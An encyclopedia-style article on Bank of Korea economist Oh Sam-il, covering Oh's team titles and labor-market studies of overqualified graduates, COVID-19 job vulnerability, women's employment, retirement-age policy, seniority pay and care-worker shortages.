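# Oh Sam-il: career and labor-market research at the Bank of Korea

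## Oh Sam-il's career and role at the Bank of Korea

Oh Sam-il (오삼일, also written Samil Oh) is an economist at the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, and heads its employment research team. The team is part of the Bank's Research Department and studies who works in South Korea, in which jobs and for what pay. Oh's research there has included the jobs most at risk in the COVID-19 pandemic, the retirement age and, since 2023, the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on employment. Much of this work appears in the BOK Issue Notes, a series of short research papers that give their authors' views, not the Bank's official position.

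### Why a central bank studies jobs

Central banks raise interest rates to slow inflation and lower them when the economy is weak. Both decisions depend partly on wages and employment. Employers may raise prices to cover higher wages, and wages affect prices most in services, where labor makes up much of the cost. Wages are also the main income of most households, so the number of people in work and what they earn largely determine how much the country spends.

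During the recovery from the pandemic, vacancies rose and unemployment fell in many countries at once, which would normally push wages up. In April 2023 a BOK Issue Note compared South Korea with other major economies and found less pressure on wages and prices than in the United States. Asia Economy's *Recovery of Korean Labor Supply Faster than US* reported that this was largely because older people kept joining the workforce. Employers in services could fill jobs without bidding up pay, and a central bank has less reason to raise interest rates when workers are not in short supply.

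A slowdown in employment growth can be just as hard to interpret. Employment may grow more slowly because there are fewer people of working age, because fewer of them want a job, or because firms have stopped recruiting. Only the last is a clear sign of weak demand, and cutting interest rates cannot increase the number of people of working age. In its Monetary and Credit Policy Report of September 2024, the Bank therefore separated the effects of population, participation and unemployment on a recent slowdown. It concluded that demand for labor had not fallen sharply, according to Asia Economy's *Employment Growth Slowed but... Not a Labor Market Contraction*.

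Economists can't directly observe the natural unemployment rate, the long-run level when the economy is neither overheated nor in a slump, so they estimate it. When unemployment is already near that level, cheaper credit tends to raise prices more than it creates jobs. Oh and a colleague, Lee Jong-ha, estimated the rate at about 3.9% for 2020 in a note that Asia Economy covered in its June 2021 article *Last Year Natural Unemployment Rate Rose to 3.9%*.

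The Research Department, where this work takes place, also produces the Bank's forecasts of growth and inflation. When its director general, Lee Ji-ho, became a deputy governor in June 2026, the Bank of Korea (한국은행, 2026) credited Lee with publishing those forecasts quarter by quarter and said the change had made monetary policy more transparent and effective. The Bank also appears to group its employment team with inflation research. Han and Oh (2025) thanked the director of its "Inflation & Labor Market Division" in *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment*, an English-language paper from October 2025.

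### Posts and dates

The title pages of Oh's papers from October 2025 and June 2026 list a post and contact details, but no education or year of entry to the Bank. Oh was working in the Research Department by December 2019, when the Bank published *하향취업의 현황과 특징*, an Issue Note by Oh and Kang Dal-hyun on graduates in jobs below their qualifications. The note listed Oh's rank as 과장 (*gwajang*).

On August 18, 2020, the Bank published a note by Oh and a researcher, Lee Sang-ah, on jobs vulnerable to COVID-19. The English version of a newspaper report on the note, Kim's *35% of Jobs Vulnerable to COVID-19*, describes Oh as "Head of Employment Analysis Team". Ten months later, however, Asia Economy's report on the natural unemployment rate described Oh as a "Deputy Director" in the same team, so it is unclear when Oh began leading it.

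The ranks of Oh's colleagues also vary in English-language reports. In January 2020 Kim, in *If Labor Is Efficiently Allocated, Income Levels Rise by About 5%*, described Changhyun Park as head of the team. Jang called Song Sangyun, another economist there, a "Manager" in July 2021, in *Long-term Unemployed Hit Hard by COVID-19*, and the team's "head" in January 2022, in *Rising Service Sector Share Causes Economic Side Effects*. Taken literally, these reports would mean that the small team had three heads in two years, and that one of them stepped down to deputy director during that time.

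Translation is the likelier explanation, and a plausible source of the confusion is the word *gwajang*, Oh's rank in 2019. In a government office, a *gwajang* runs a division. The statistics agency's release on employment in August 2023, *2023년 8월 고용동향* (2023), lists one as the official in charge of employment statistics. At the Bank of Korea, however, *gwajang* is a staff rank. The title page of the June 2026 paper *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?") (Suh, Oh and Yoon, 2026) lists Suh Dong-hyun as a *gwajang* in the employment team and Oh as its 팀장 (*timjang*), or team head. Translating *gwajang* as "head" can therefore make a Bank of Korea staff member sound like a manager. This may well have happened to Oh in 2020, and in any case the English reports are too inconsistent to date an appointment.

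Asia Economy's *AI Taking Jobs from Highly Educated Professionals like Doctors and Accountants*, published on November 16, 2023, provides firmer evidence. It is also a translation, but it describes Oh as head of the Employment Analysis Team and later as "Team leader Oh", which matches *timjang* and not *gwajang*. It identifies Han Ji-woo separately as a researcher in the team. If the "Deputy Director" of June 2021 is right, Oh became team leader in the twenty-nine months between the two reports.

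The team was renamed while Oh led it, between November 2023, when it was still the Employment Analysis Team, and February 2025, when Oh's title was head of the Employment Research Team (고용연구팀). English papers call the same unit the Labor Market Research Team. On October 30, 2025, the title page of Han and Oh's English paper listed Oh as head of the "Labor Market Research Team", while Asia Economy's report on the same study, *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years*, listed Oh as head of the "Employment Research Team". The English paper gives the same telephone number and email address for Oh as the Korean paper of June 2026.

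Oh still headed the employment research team in the Bank of Korea's Research Department on October 28, 2026. Seoul Shinmun's *주제발표하는 오삼일 한국은행 조사국 고용연구팀장* (2026), a Korean-language report published that day, identifies Oh by that position in its coverage of Oh's talk on AI and productivity at the Seoul Future Conference.

### Issue Notes and their authors

An Issue Note is closer to a policy briefing than to a journal article. The June 2026 paper, number 12 in that year's series, is typical. It has seventeen pages, with a one-page summary in numbered points at the front and the regression tables in a box near the end. The Bank publishes the notes free on its website, and some, such as Han and Oh's, are also available in English.

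Each Issue Note carries a disclaimer before its argument. In the Korean version, the authors state that the contents are their personal views and not the official view of the Bank. They ask anyone who reports or quotes the paper to name them, and they take responsibility for any remaining errors. In the slightly softer English version, the views "do not necessarily reflect the official views of the Bank of Korea", so the Bank may agree with them. Under either version, a recommendation in an Issue Note commits only its authors, not the people who vote on interest rates. The Monetary and Credit Policy Report, by contrast, presents the Bank's own views.

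Newspapers often attribute staff findings to the Bank itself. Asia Economy's article of November 2023 quoted Oh and Han by name but attributed the paper's conclusions on education and training to "the Bank of Korea". In August 2026 Asia Economy's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* likewise opened with what the Bank "has analyzed". This is understandable, because the authors sign with their job titles, the Bank holds the copyright, and its communications department answers questions about the contents. Treating an Issue Note as a private opinion would be just as misleading, since Bank staff write it as part of their jobs. It is staff research that the Bank has chosen to publish without adopting its conclusions.

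The disclaimer also affects how much of the team's work can be attributed to Oh, because a team head is responsible for the research program and authors are responsible for their own papers. The July 2021 note on the pandemic's lasting damage to the labor market came from the same team, but Song Sangyun and Kim Haeun wrote it, before Oh's promotion. Oh is listed second on the papers of October 2025 and June 2026, and third, after Lee Soo-min and Lee Hamin, on a study of the post-pandemic recovery, according to Central Banking's *BoK examines South Korea's post-Covid jobs recovery*.

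The order of names on these papers is a poor guide to who did what. The three names on the June 2026 paper are in Korean alphabetical order, and the paper does not state who did which part. Asia Economy reported that Oh "led" the October 2025 study, although Han Jinsu's name comes first. A byline is good evidence that Oh shares responsibility for a paper's claims, but poor evidence of who designed the analysis or ran the numbers.

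The head's job includes explaining the team's work to the public. In the November 2023 coverage, Oh told reporters how the team had built its measure and why some occupations scored unexpectedly low, while Han Ji-woo gave the projections for jobs and wages. Such remarks can go beyond the paper's findings, so Oh's newspaper quotations and the findings in an Issue Note are best treated separately, even when they appear in the same article.

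### Two sources of data

Much of what the team can establish depends on two sets of figures, which count different people in different ways.

South Korea's public pension scheme, the National Pension, keeps administrative records of everyone enrolled in it, and researchers can use the number of subscribers to count jobs by age and industry. Asia Economy reported in October 2025 that the records cover about 16 million people and are the country's largest administrative source on employment. This near-complete coverage makes it easier to study small groups. A sample survey may include only a handful of people in their twenties who work in publishing, so a change of two or three of them would look like a trend. Han and Oh matched the number of subscribers in each age group and industry with a score for how far AI can do that industry's tasks, and followed the figures over time.

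The records are much weaker on details that the pension scheme does not need. They show a worker's industry, but not the worker's tasks or whether the employer uses AI. Asia Economy was therefore wrong to write of growth in exposed "occupations", since Han and Oh's figures are for industries, and an exposed industry employs cleaners and drivers as well as programmers. The records also don't show why someone left. A 24-year-old who disappears from the rolls may have been laid off, returned to university or moved into work outside the scheme. Compulsory enrollment ends at 60, so there is less data on the ages that matter most for a study of retirement.

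For the Economically Active Population Survey, interviewers visit a sample of households and ask what the people in them are doing, whether or not an employer has registered them. In its release, the agency says the survey measures the supply of labor and warns users not to treat the results as interchangeable with those of business surveys, which measure demand. Household visits pick up people whom business surveys tend to miss: the self-employed, unpaid members of a family business, small family farms and people who do manufacturing piecework at home. A woman who keeps the books in her husband's restaurant without a wage counts as employed in this survey but would not appear in a count of payroll jobs.

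South Korea's official employment and unemployment rates come from the survey. It is very useful because it can separate people who are looking for work from those who are not. But people who stop looking are counted as outside the labor force rather than unemployed, so the unemployment rate can stay low while jobs disappear. In 2020 the unemployment rate averaged 4.0%, while a broader official measure was 13.6%. That measure also counts people who want more hours and people who would like a job but do not fully meet the definition of unemployed.

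The statistics agency has revised the survey's figures for 2000 to 2017 to fit new population estimates, and has reclassified industries and occupations back to 2013. Each January it also recalculates the seasonally adjusted series from the beginning. A figure in an old Issue Note may therefore differ from today's figure for the same month without either being a mistake.

The difference between a count and a rate matters most for young people, whom the Bank's employment studies usually define as those aged 15 to 29. South Korea has fewer of them every year, so the number of young pension subscribers would fall even if every young person's chance of finding a job stayed the same. Oh acknowledged in October 2025 that the shrinking population explained part of the decline in youth employment. The survey's employment rate accounts for this because it divides the number of people in work by the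 number in the age group. But the survey's household sample can't cover dozens of industries in as much detail as the pension records. Neither source includes data on AI use at work, so the Research Department ran its own household survey in 2025 to collect it.

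## Employment studies from the pandemic and the recovery

From 2019 to 2025, the Bank's employment economists published studies that sorted jobs or workers into groups and counted the people in each. Oh wrote several and explained others to reporters who did not name the authors.

### Graduates in jobs below their qualifications

Workers are overqualified when they have more education than their job requires. One way to measure this is to ask them. Kim Ki-hong (2018), of the Korea Labor Institute, did so in *고학력 청년 신규 취업자의 하향취업*, a brief on young graduates in new jobs. He warned, however, that being new to a job can bias the answers. The alternative is to decide which occupations suit a graduate and count the graduates working in other occupations.

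Oh and Kang Dal-hyun's note of December 2019 took the second approach and counted graduates in service and sales work, among other jobs, as overqualified. The share of graduates who were overqualified rose from 23.6% around 2000 to 30.5% in September 2019, according to HanCinema's *More University Graduates Take Jobs They're Overqualified for*. By then South Korea had 15.12 million graduates and 10.8 million suitable jobs. The 15.12 million includes graduates of all ages, as the British Council's *30% of Korean Graduates Overqualified for Their Jobs* (2020) shows. HanCinema described them as students about to graduate, which is impossible in a country of some 52 million people.

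The number of graduates had been growing by 4.3% a year and the number of suitable jobs by only 2.8%. But a shortage of suitable jobs can't fully explain overqualification, because nearly a quarter of graduates were already overqualified at the start of the period, when there were 6.31 million suitable jobs for 6.33 million graduates. People without degrees must have held some of those jobs.

The overqualification rate varied widely by field of study. It was 30.6% for natural science graduates but 10.0% in education and 6.6% in medicine, where a degree leads directly to a profession. Overqualified graduates earned 1.77 million won a month on average, 38% less than graduates in suitable jobs. Their jobs may not explain the whole difference, since employers might have paid some of these graduates less in any occupation.

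Only 4.6% of overqualified graduates had a suitable job a year later, while 85.6% were still overqualified for their jobs and the rest were out of work. HanCinema put the US figure at almost 30%, though more graduates there start out overqualified. The figures cover only one year, so they don't show how many moved up later.

### Measuring vulnerability to COVID-19

In August 2020, Oh and Lee Sang-ah sorted jobs again, this time by how easily an epidemic could interrupt them. They scored jobs on whether the work is essential, whether people can do it from home, and how much close contact it involves. No Korean scores existed, so they adapted American ones. 김, 이 and colleagues reused and explained the classification in *Gaps in working-age social risk experience and response to the COVID-19 crisis* (2022), a report for a South Korean research institute.

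The work-from-home and contact scores both come from O\*NET, a survey of American workers in each occupation about their tasks and surroundings. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman classified an occupation as impossible to do from home if the typical worker rarely uses email, works outdoors every day, spends most of the time walking or running, or meets any of several similar conditions. The contact score combines how physically close people work to customers and colleagues with how often they are exposed to disease.

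Whether a job counts as essential depends on its industry, not its occupation. An industry is essential if governments left it open in every region the original researchers examined. Oh and Lee Sang-ah converted the American occupation and industry codes into international codes and then into Korean ones. They could then calculate the share of all employed people whose jobs had each trait.

Dingel and Neiman found that almost no food preparation work can be done at home. It is also high-contact work, coming fourth for physical closeness in a ranking of 23 occupational groups that 김 and colleagues reproduce. Whether a food preparation job is essential depends on the industry. A cook in a restaurant that a lockdown would close has all three vulnerable traits, but a hospital cook's job is essential because the hospital stays open. Teachers rank sixth for closeness but are the group best able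 to work from home.

By this method, Kim reported, 42% of workers were in non-essential jobs, 74% could not work from home and 55% had high-contact jobs. The estimate of 35% at risk under a strict lockdown counts workers in both of the first two groups, regardless of contact. The remaining 7 percentage points of the 42% were people who could keep working from home when a lockdown closed their workplaces. Oh used contact to assess the longer term, warning that the 46% of workers in high-contact jobs that cannot be done from home would usually wait longest for a recovery. About 23% of jobs had all three traits.

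The American scores are a weak point in Oh and Lee Sang-ah's estimate. Kim and colleagues applied Dingel and Neiman's checklist to a Korean occupational survey and found that 28.3% of jobs were at least half suited to working from home. The share fell to 23.7% with questions they thought fitted South Korea better. Oh and Lee's figures imply 26%, between the two, so their total looks reasonable. Estimates for individual occupations varied more with the questions used. Among business and finance professionals, 85% of jobs could be done from home on one set of questions and 36% on the other.

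Women, young people, the self-employed and people on low incomes were more likely to hold the vulnerable jobs. Workers with a high school education or less were 7 to 24 percentage points more likely than graduates to hold jobs with the traits that made them vulnerable. A lockdown would therefore have done the most harm to people with the fewest resources.

The 35% figure counts people who could not work in a lockdown, which South Korea never imposed. It is not a forecast of job losses. Even in a lockdown, employers can put staff on leave, and official statistics count people on temporary leave as employed. In February 2021, employment was only 1.8% lower than a year earlier, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *The Impact of the Pandemic on Women in the Korean Labor Market* (2021).

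The classification was more useful for showing where the losses fell. Kim's report gives each group's contribution to the drop in employment between March and June 2020:

| Type of job | Share of all workers | Share of the fall in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential | 42% | 106% |
| Cannot be done from home | 74% | 77% |
| High contact | 55% | 107% |

Non-essential and high-contact jobs accounted for more than 100% of the decline, which means that employment outside each group grew. Jobs that cannot be done from home lost roughly their proportional share, so in those months this trait alone did little to predict who would lose work. That makes sense without a lockdown, because customers were avoiding restaurants and shops, while factory workers who could not work from home could still go to the factory. Oh similarly argued that people had voluntarily behaved much as a lockdown would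 have required. Few employers were using remote work anyway. 김 and colleagues calculated that 4.4% of employees worked remotely in August 2020, far fewer than could have.

### Women, the self-employed and the uncounted unemployed

In May 2021 Oh and Lee Jong-ha published a paper on women's employment. Earlier recessions had hit men harder. After the 1997 financial crisis, men's employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points more than women's. During the pandemic, the number of employed women fell as much as 5.4% below its February 2020 level, while the number of employed men fell at most 2.4%, Asia Economy reported.

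The paper gave two reasons. Women held many of the jobs in the industries that lost customers, including 67% of those in education and 52% in retail, hotels and restaurants. Schools and daycare centers also closed, and mothers did most of the extra childcare. Married women accounted for 95% of the fall in employment among women aged 30 to 45.

The 95% figure partly reflects how many women of that age are married, so the rates of decline are better evidence. Bloomberg's *Married Women Take Brunt of Pandemic Hit to Korean Employment* (2021) reported that the number of employed single women fell by about 6% and recovered within six months, while the number of employed married women fell by 10% and had not recovered. The drop was also greater for mothers with more children, and greatest for those with children aged 7 to 12. Differences between industries alone would not easily produce that pattern,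 so the childcare explanation is convincing even though the data do not show why each woman left work.

The authors worried that automation would permanently replace some of the lost jobs. Two years later, women's employment had more than recovered. A Bank note of May 2023 put women's employment rate 1.8 percentage points above its January 2020 level, against 0.3 points for men, according to Asia Economy's *"She Has Returned"... Female Employment Growth Surpasses Male Post-Pandemic*. Employment recovered faster among married women than among single women. The article quotes Oh, who saw the gains as a return to the pre-pandemic rise, but does not say who wrote the note. The gains went mainly to highly educated women and to industries such as information technology and health care. Employment among less educated women was flat, so the women who lost work in 2020 were not necessarily the ones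 who found it later.

Oh also explained a study of the self-employed to the press in June 2021, although the reports on it name no authors. The number of self-employed people had fallen by only 1.4% in 2020, to 5.53 million. But the number with employees fell by 11%, from 1.54 million to 1.37 million, while the number working alone rose by 2.2% to 4.16 million, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pandemic wiped out self-employed with staffs*. Oh attributed the fall in employers to the rent and wages they have to pay even when customers stay away. Many of the new sole operators were couriers, whom the statistics class as self-employed.

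Of the owners with staff who closed between February 2020 and February 2021, about a quarter were still out of work and only 6.9% had carried on alone. Little of the growth in solo work therefore probably came from small firms letting their staff go. The number of self-employed people in hotels and restaurants fell by just 1.5%, but Oh did not take this as a sign that the industry was healthy, because opening a restaurant is expensive and owners who have invested in one put off closing it.

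The official unemployment rate also understated the damage. In September 2021, a Bank note recalculated the rate to include people whom the pandemic had kept from looking for work. Jang (2021) reported in *The Actual Unemployment Rate May Be 0.29%p Higher Than the Official Figure* that the adjusted rate was 0.29 percentage points higher than the official one on average and 0.78 points higher during the second wave of infections. The gap was widest for young people, averaging 0.74 points.

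Another note, in December 2021, compared employment by skill level. Third-quarter employment was down 1.7% in mid-skilled jobs such as office work, sales and assembly, but up 0.5% in high-skilled jobs and 3.9% in low-skilled ones. Wage growth had also slowed most in mid-skilled jobs, according to Jang, in *Job Losses Among Office and Sales Workers Due to COVID-19*. The note attributed this to employers cutting jobs that are relatively easy to automate. But mid-skilled jobs had been declining since the mid-1990s, so the pandemic continued an existing trend. Oh commented on the findings as the team's deputy head, and the coverage again names no authors.

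### The "jobs-rich recovery"

Employment usually recovers slowly after a recession, and Kim reported in *Bank of Korea's Warning* that another Bank note, in December 2020, had warned of a "jobless" recovery. Employment instead grew quickly, and in October 2023 Lee Soo-min, Lee Hamin and Oh sought to explain why, using data on employment, workforce participation and hours worked.

Their first explanation was the fast recovery of contact-intensive services such as restaurants. These jobs need little training, so many people can do them, and many applicants will accept the low pay. In 2020, by contrast, Oh had expected high-contact jobs to take a long time to come back.

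The second explanation was that people worked shorter hours, partly because more of them worked part-time. A restaurant that needs 760 hours of work a week can employ 19 people for 40 hours each or 20 people for 38. The authors applied this arithmetic to the whole economy and estimated that shorter hours had raised employment by an average of 930,000 people between early 2020 and mid-2023, according to Asia Economy's *Female 'Employment Boom Growth' in Korea Evident*.

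The calculation assumes that employers need the same total hours however they divide them up. It also treats shorter hours as the cause of extra employment, but the reverse can happen. When a parent who had stayed at home takes a part-time job, employment rises and average hours fall, although nobody else's hours have changed. The 930,000 figure is better read as a measure of how much employment growth came with shorter hours than as the number of jobs that shorter hours created.

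The paper also credited flexible working and employers who held on to staff because replacements were hard to find. The share of married women using flexible arrangements rose from 14.4% in 2019 to over 20% in 2021 and 2022. The paper projected that if women's participation kept rising and the gap with men narrowed to the American level, the labor supply would be larger by an average of 1.52 million people a year from 2023 to 2052. This must mean 1.52 million more workers in a typical year than otherwise, because adding that many every year for thirty years would total more than 45 million, well above the country's entire workforce.

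The growth in jobs did not raise output per worker. In most recessions, some workers move from less productive industries to more productive ones, which raises average productivity. Oh said that this happened much less after the pandemic, and that many of the people entering work took less productive jobs.

### Experienced hiring and young workers

Young people face a different obstacle when employers prefer experienced applicants, and a Bank note of February 2025 estimated its effect. Oh led the team by then, but the study should not be counted as Oh's. Asia Economy's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s* quoted Cha Min-seok on the findings and called Cha the team's head, which is probably another mistranslated rank.

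The estimates come from a search-and-matching model, a mathematical model in which employers and job seekers take time to find each other. The economists first set the model to match the present, when the share of people in regular jobs is 17 percentage points lower for those in their 20s than for those in their 30s. When they removed experienced hiring from the model, the gap shrank by about 40%, to 10 points.

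This 40% measures the effect of all experienced hiring, because it comes from a comparison with a labor market that has none. Some employers have always hired experienced workers, so the recent "expansion" of the practice, to which Asia Economy attributed the 40%, must account for less. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the model, because nobody can observe the South Korean labor market without experienced hiring.

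The estimate of lifetime income follows a new worker for 30 years. With experienced hiring, time spent in work falls by 9%, from 21.7 years to 19.7, and the present value of income falls by 13.4%, from 390 million won to 340 million. Present value counts money earned soon as worth more than the same amount earned later. That may be why income falls by more than working time, since the lost years come mostly at the start of a career.

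The economists also tested what would happen if inexperienced people became discouraged and put 30% less effort into looking for work. The employment rate for people in their 20s fell by a further 5.4 points, but the gap with those in their 30s widened by only 1.1 points. The rate for people in their 30s must therefore have fallen by about 4.3 points, presumably because people who miss out on experience in their 20s still lack it ten years later.

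A January 2026 Bank note supports the idea that starting work late has lasting effects. Young people who had been out of work for one year had a 66.1% chance of having a regular job five years later, compared with 56.2% for those who had been out of work for three years, according to Asia Economy's *One Additional Year of Youth Unemployment Leads to a 6.7% Drop*. Part of the difference may arise because people who struggle to find a first job would also struggle to keep one. Asia Economy reported that in August 2026 the Bank linked the preference for experienced workers to AI as well.

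The 2025 note suggested that young people might do better to start quickly in a small firm or a non-regular job and build a career from there. The advice is sensible if such jobs lead to better ones. Oh and Kang's 2019 figures are a reason for caution, since so few overqualified graduates had moved up a year later, although a job in a small firm is not always below a graduate's qualifications. The Bank's economists recognized the difficulty and said that the gaps in pay and job security would have to narrow first.

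## Studies of ageing, retirement and wages

South Korea's working-age population peaked in 2018 and is on course to shrink by 30% by 2050, according to *Healthy Aging and Labor Market Participation in Korea*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Lagerborg and Selim (2025). Oh's main study of the problem is *초고령사회와 고령층 계속근로 방안*, an Issue Note of April 2025 on how older people could stay in work longer. Oh's team wrote it with Kim Dae-il, an economist at Seoul National University. A Bank of Korea paper from the next month cites it as "Oh et al.", so Oh is evidently listed first.

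If the share of people in work stayed the same for each sex and age group, the number of employees would fall by 1.41 million, or 6.4%, over ten years, and GDP would end up 3.3% lower, according to the study's projection, reported in *Continued Employment of the Elderly in Super-Aged Korea Is Unavoidable* (The Asia Business Daily, Asia Economy's English edition). The assumption is probably pessimistic. Lagerborg and Selim show that older people's participation in the workforce rose from 62% to 72% between 1980 and 2024, and a further rise would offset some of the loss.

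### The 2016 retirement law

ソン (2022) reported in *60歳定年義務化以降の労働市場の変化* that only 17.5% of South Korean workplaces required staff to leave at a fixed age in 2012, but 56% of those set the age below 60, most often at 55 or 58. A law of May 2013 made 60 the minimum retirement age. It took effect in January 2016 for public institutions and workplaces with at least 300 staff, and a year later for everyone else. The government encouraged employers to reduce older workers' pay in return and subsidized cuts of 10% or more, but the law did not overhaul the pay system.

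Employment among people in their late fifties might have risen after 2016 even without the law, so simply comparing the years before and after could mislead. Joseph Han of the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank, used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing changes in employment across workplaces according to how many of their staff could stay on because of the law. If employment changes more where the law affects more people, the extra change is probably due to the law. Han reports in *The effects of delayed mandatory retirement on elderly and youth employment* that for each person who could stay on, workplaces had 0.6 more workers aged 55 to 60 and 0.2 fewer aged 15 to 29.

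In *정년 연장의 고용효과* (2021), Kim Dae-il studied men aged 55 to 59 from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law still raised their employment, but by less than Han had estimated for its earliest period. The 2025 study followed the effects to 2024 and also found that they faded. Over the whole period, the law raised the employment rate of people aged 55 to 59 by 1.8 percentage points, or about 80,000 jobs. Regular jobs grew by more, about 100,000, which implies that temporary and casual work in this age group declined. Oh attributed the fading to employers encouraging staff to retire early.

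Most of the gains went to people in large or unionized firms, where jobs were already the most secure. Young people lost out in the same firms. The study covered those aged 23 to 27, a narrower group than the 15-to-29 range used in most of the Bank's work. Their employment fell by 6.9%, or about 110,000 people, and their regular employment fell by 3.3%, or about 40,000.

News reports usually summarize these results as 0.4 to 1.5 fewer young workers for each additional older worker. The two ends of this range appear to count different jobs rather than mark a margin of error. Dividing the 40,000 regular jobs that young people lost by the 100,000 that older people gained gives 0.4. For all employees, including temporary ones, dividing the loss of 110,000 by the gain of 80,000 gives about 1.4, which is close to 1.5 allowing for rounding.

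Han's results imply a smaller loss, about one young worker for every three older workers who stayed, although they cover an earlier period and a wider age group. 송, 전 and 조 (2024), in *60세 정년 의무화가 청년 및 장년고용에 미친 영향*, also used difference-in-differences but found that employment fell among both older and young workers. They also found that firms began cutting staff before 2016 in anticipation of the law. A study that treats 2015 as a normal year would miss those early cuts. All three studies find that young people lost jobs, but they differ on how many, and on whether older workers gained any.

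The 2025 study also found that between 2013 and 2019 wages fell most for middle-aged workers, who can most easily do the same jobs as their older colleagues. Older workers' wages barely changed. The losses were smaller in a comparison extending to 2023, perhaps because employers had by then found other ways to save money.

### Why seniority pay makes older workers expensive

Under seniority pay, wages rise with each year of service, regardless of performance. Suppose a firm hires a 30-year-old for 31 million won a year and raises the salary by 2 million won every year, while the employee's work is worth 60 million won every year. The firm pays a total of 225 million won less than the work is worth over the first 15 years and 225 million won more over the next 15, with the salary reaching 89 million won in the last year before the employee turns 60.

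The firm breaks even if the employee leaves at 60. Five more years on the same pay scale would cost 475 million won for work worth 300 million, a loss of 175 million. Firms can't easily cut the pay of long-serving staff or dismiss them, but they can hire fewer people. In this example, the salary of one 60-year-old would pay for almost three new recruits.

Lagerborg and Selim add that severance pay also grows with length of service, and that many workers leave before 55 because employers want to avoid these costs. A higher legal retirement age does not help workers who have already left.

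Seniority pay may also explain why South Korea's results differ from those abroad. A 12-country project by the economists Jonathan Gruber, Kevin Milligan and David Wise found no evidence that keeping older people in work reduces youth employment. An economy does not have a fixed number of jobs, and older workers spend their wages on things other people produce. An August 2026 column in the Korea JoongAng Daily argued that South Korea is an exception because its wages rise unusually steeply with seniority. But studies of individual workplaces, such as Han's, can exaggerate the national loss of youth jobs, because young people who do not get a job at one firm may find one at another.

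### Rehiring or a later retirement age

Oh and the other authors opposed raising the legal retirement age while seniority pay remained in place. They proposed that people still retire at 60 but could then return to work under a new contract with different pay and duties. The government would first encourage employers to rehire voluntarily, with larger and more flexible subsidies than the existing 900,000 won per worker each quarter. Later it would require employers to rehire anyone who wanted to stay, except poor performers and others who failed criteria agreed by management and workers. Oh warned that an immediate obligation to rehire would strengthen workers' bargaining position and make pay harder to reform.

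The model was Japan, which extended working lives in stages over almost thirty years. Japanese employers could raise the retirement age, abolish it or rehire people after retirement, and wages fell by about 40%. The same cut would reduce the salary in the example above from 89 million won to about 53 million, which is less than the employee's work is worth.

The authors estimated that if people could keep working until 65, GDP would be 0.9% to 1.4% higher after ten years, offsetting about a third of the loss from the shrinking population. Assuming a 40% pay cut, they calculated that a rehired worker would earn 1.79 million won a month more than in a government job for older people, and would later receive 140,000 won a month more in pension. This comparison favours rehiring, because most of those government jobs are closer to paid volunteering than to ordinary employment. Someone who could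 otherwise find private work would gain less.

Oh said rehiring showed no significant harm to youth employment. Rehiring people at their old salaries would cost firms as much as a later retirement age, so much depends on the pay cut. By 2024, 37.9% of companies were already rehiring retirees, but the practice was most common where pay depended less on seniority. The large firms that cut youth hiring after 2016 may find rehiring harder to adopt.

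Unions want the legal retirement age to match the state pension age. The pension age is now 63 and will reach 65 in 2033 (Yoon, 2026, *Retire at 60, get a pension at 65*). People born in 1969 or later who retire at 60 could therefore spend five years with neither a salary nor a pension. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions calls this gap an "income crevasse". It opposes rehiring schemes that let employers choose whom to keep, and any exemption that would let them worsen pay or conditions (Kim Yong-hun, 2026, *KCTU calls for retirement age extension legislation this year*).

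The union responded to concerns about youth jobs by citing a Gallup Korea poll in which 71% of people in their 20s and 77% of those in their 30s supported a later retirement age. The poll suggests that most young people don't see the change as against their interests, but it doesn't show whether firms would hire fewer of them.

Kim Sung-hee, a professor of labor studies at Korea University, offered a stronger reply in Park Ung's *Korea's push to raise retirement age raises fears over youth job market* (2026), arguing that older and younger people often do not compete because they have different skills and want different jobs. Kim accepted that they do compete for posts in large companies and the public sector. Kim would remove the fixed limits on staff and wages at public institutions instead of keeping the retirement age low. Oh's findings fit this account fairly well, since the losses among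 young people were greatest in large firms.

Employers emphasize the cost of raising the retirement age. The Asia Business Daily's *Annual Additional Cost of 30 Trillion Won if Retirement Age Extended* reported an estimate that retirement at 65 would eventually cost 30.2 trillion won a year for about 590,000 workers, enough to employ 902,000 young people. This is the cost of employing the older workers before subtracting the value of what they produce, and the comparison with young people is not a forecast of job losses.

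Human Rights Watch's *Punished For Getting Older* argues that mandatory retirement, age-based pay cuts and re-employment programs all harm older workers. On that view, rehiring at 60 on lower pay is unfair to people who can still do their old jobs, and raising the compulsory retirement age to 65 only delays the unfairness.

Others would combine rehiring with a higher legal retirement age. At a joint symposium with the Bank in May 2025, KDI's president, Dongchul Cho, favored starting with rehiring and then gradually raising the legal age alongside labor market reform. A bill that 62 lawmakers submitted on December 3, 2026 would raise the legal age to 61 in 2029 and then by a year every two years, reaching 65 in 2037. From 2028, employers would also have to rehire retirees who want to stay (이, 2026, *소병훈, '2037년 정년 65세' 법안 발의…2028년부터 재고용 의무화*).

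Someone born in 1969 would retire at 61 and could then work one more year under a new contract. That would still leave three years before the pension begins. People born in 1973 would be the first to work until 65 without being rehired.

The bill would make rehiring compulsory after only one year of preparation, which is faster than Oh recommended. Until 2036, however, employers could change pay for the additional years of work after consulting staff, without the majority consent they would normally need, though seniority pay before age 60 would remain.

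Twenty months of talks between unions and employers ended without agreement. Employers wanted the right to choose whom they rehire and a permanent exemption on pay, and unions rejected both, according to 한 and 옥 (2026) in *2037년 법정 정년 65세로…2028년부터 퇴직 후 재고용*.

### Care workers and the minimum wage

An ageing population also needs more care. At a seminar with KDI in March 2024, the Bank presented *돌봄서비스 인력난 및 비용 부담 완화 방안*, an Issue Note on the shortage of care workers. Oh led the employment team by then but is not a confirmed author.

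The Bank of Korea estimated a shortage of 190,000 carers for children and for sick or older people in 2022. It projected that the shortage would grow to between 380,000 and 710,000 in 2032 and between 610,000 and 1.55 million in 2042. Headlines used the highest figure, at which the supply of workers would meet about 30% of demand.

In 2023 a private caregiver for a patient in a long-term care hospital already cost about 3.7 million won a month, 1.7 times the median income of households headed by someone aged 65 or over, according to the editorial *Foreign caregivers*. A nanny cost 2.64 million won, more than half the median income of households headed by someone in their 30s. Families who can't pay must provide the care themselves, and often do less paid work as a result. The Korea Times' *Shortage of caregivers will lead to $57.6 bil. economic loss* (2024) reported that the resulting loss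 could reach 77 trillion won by 2042.

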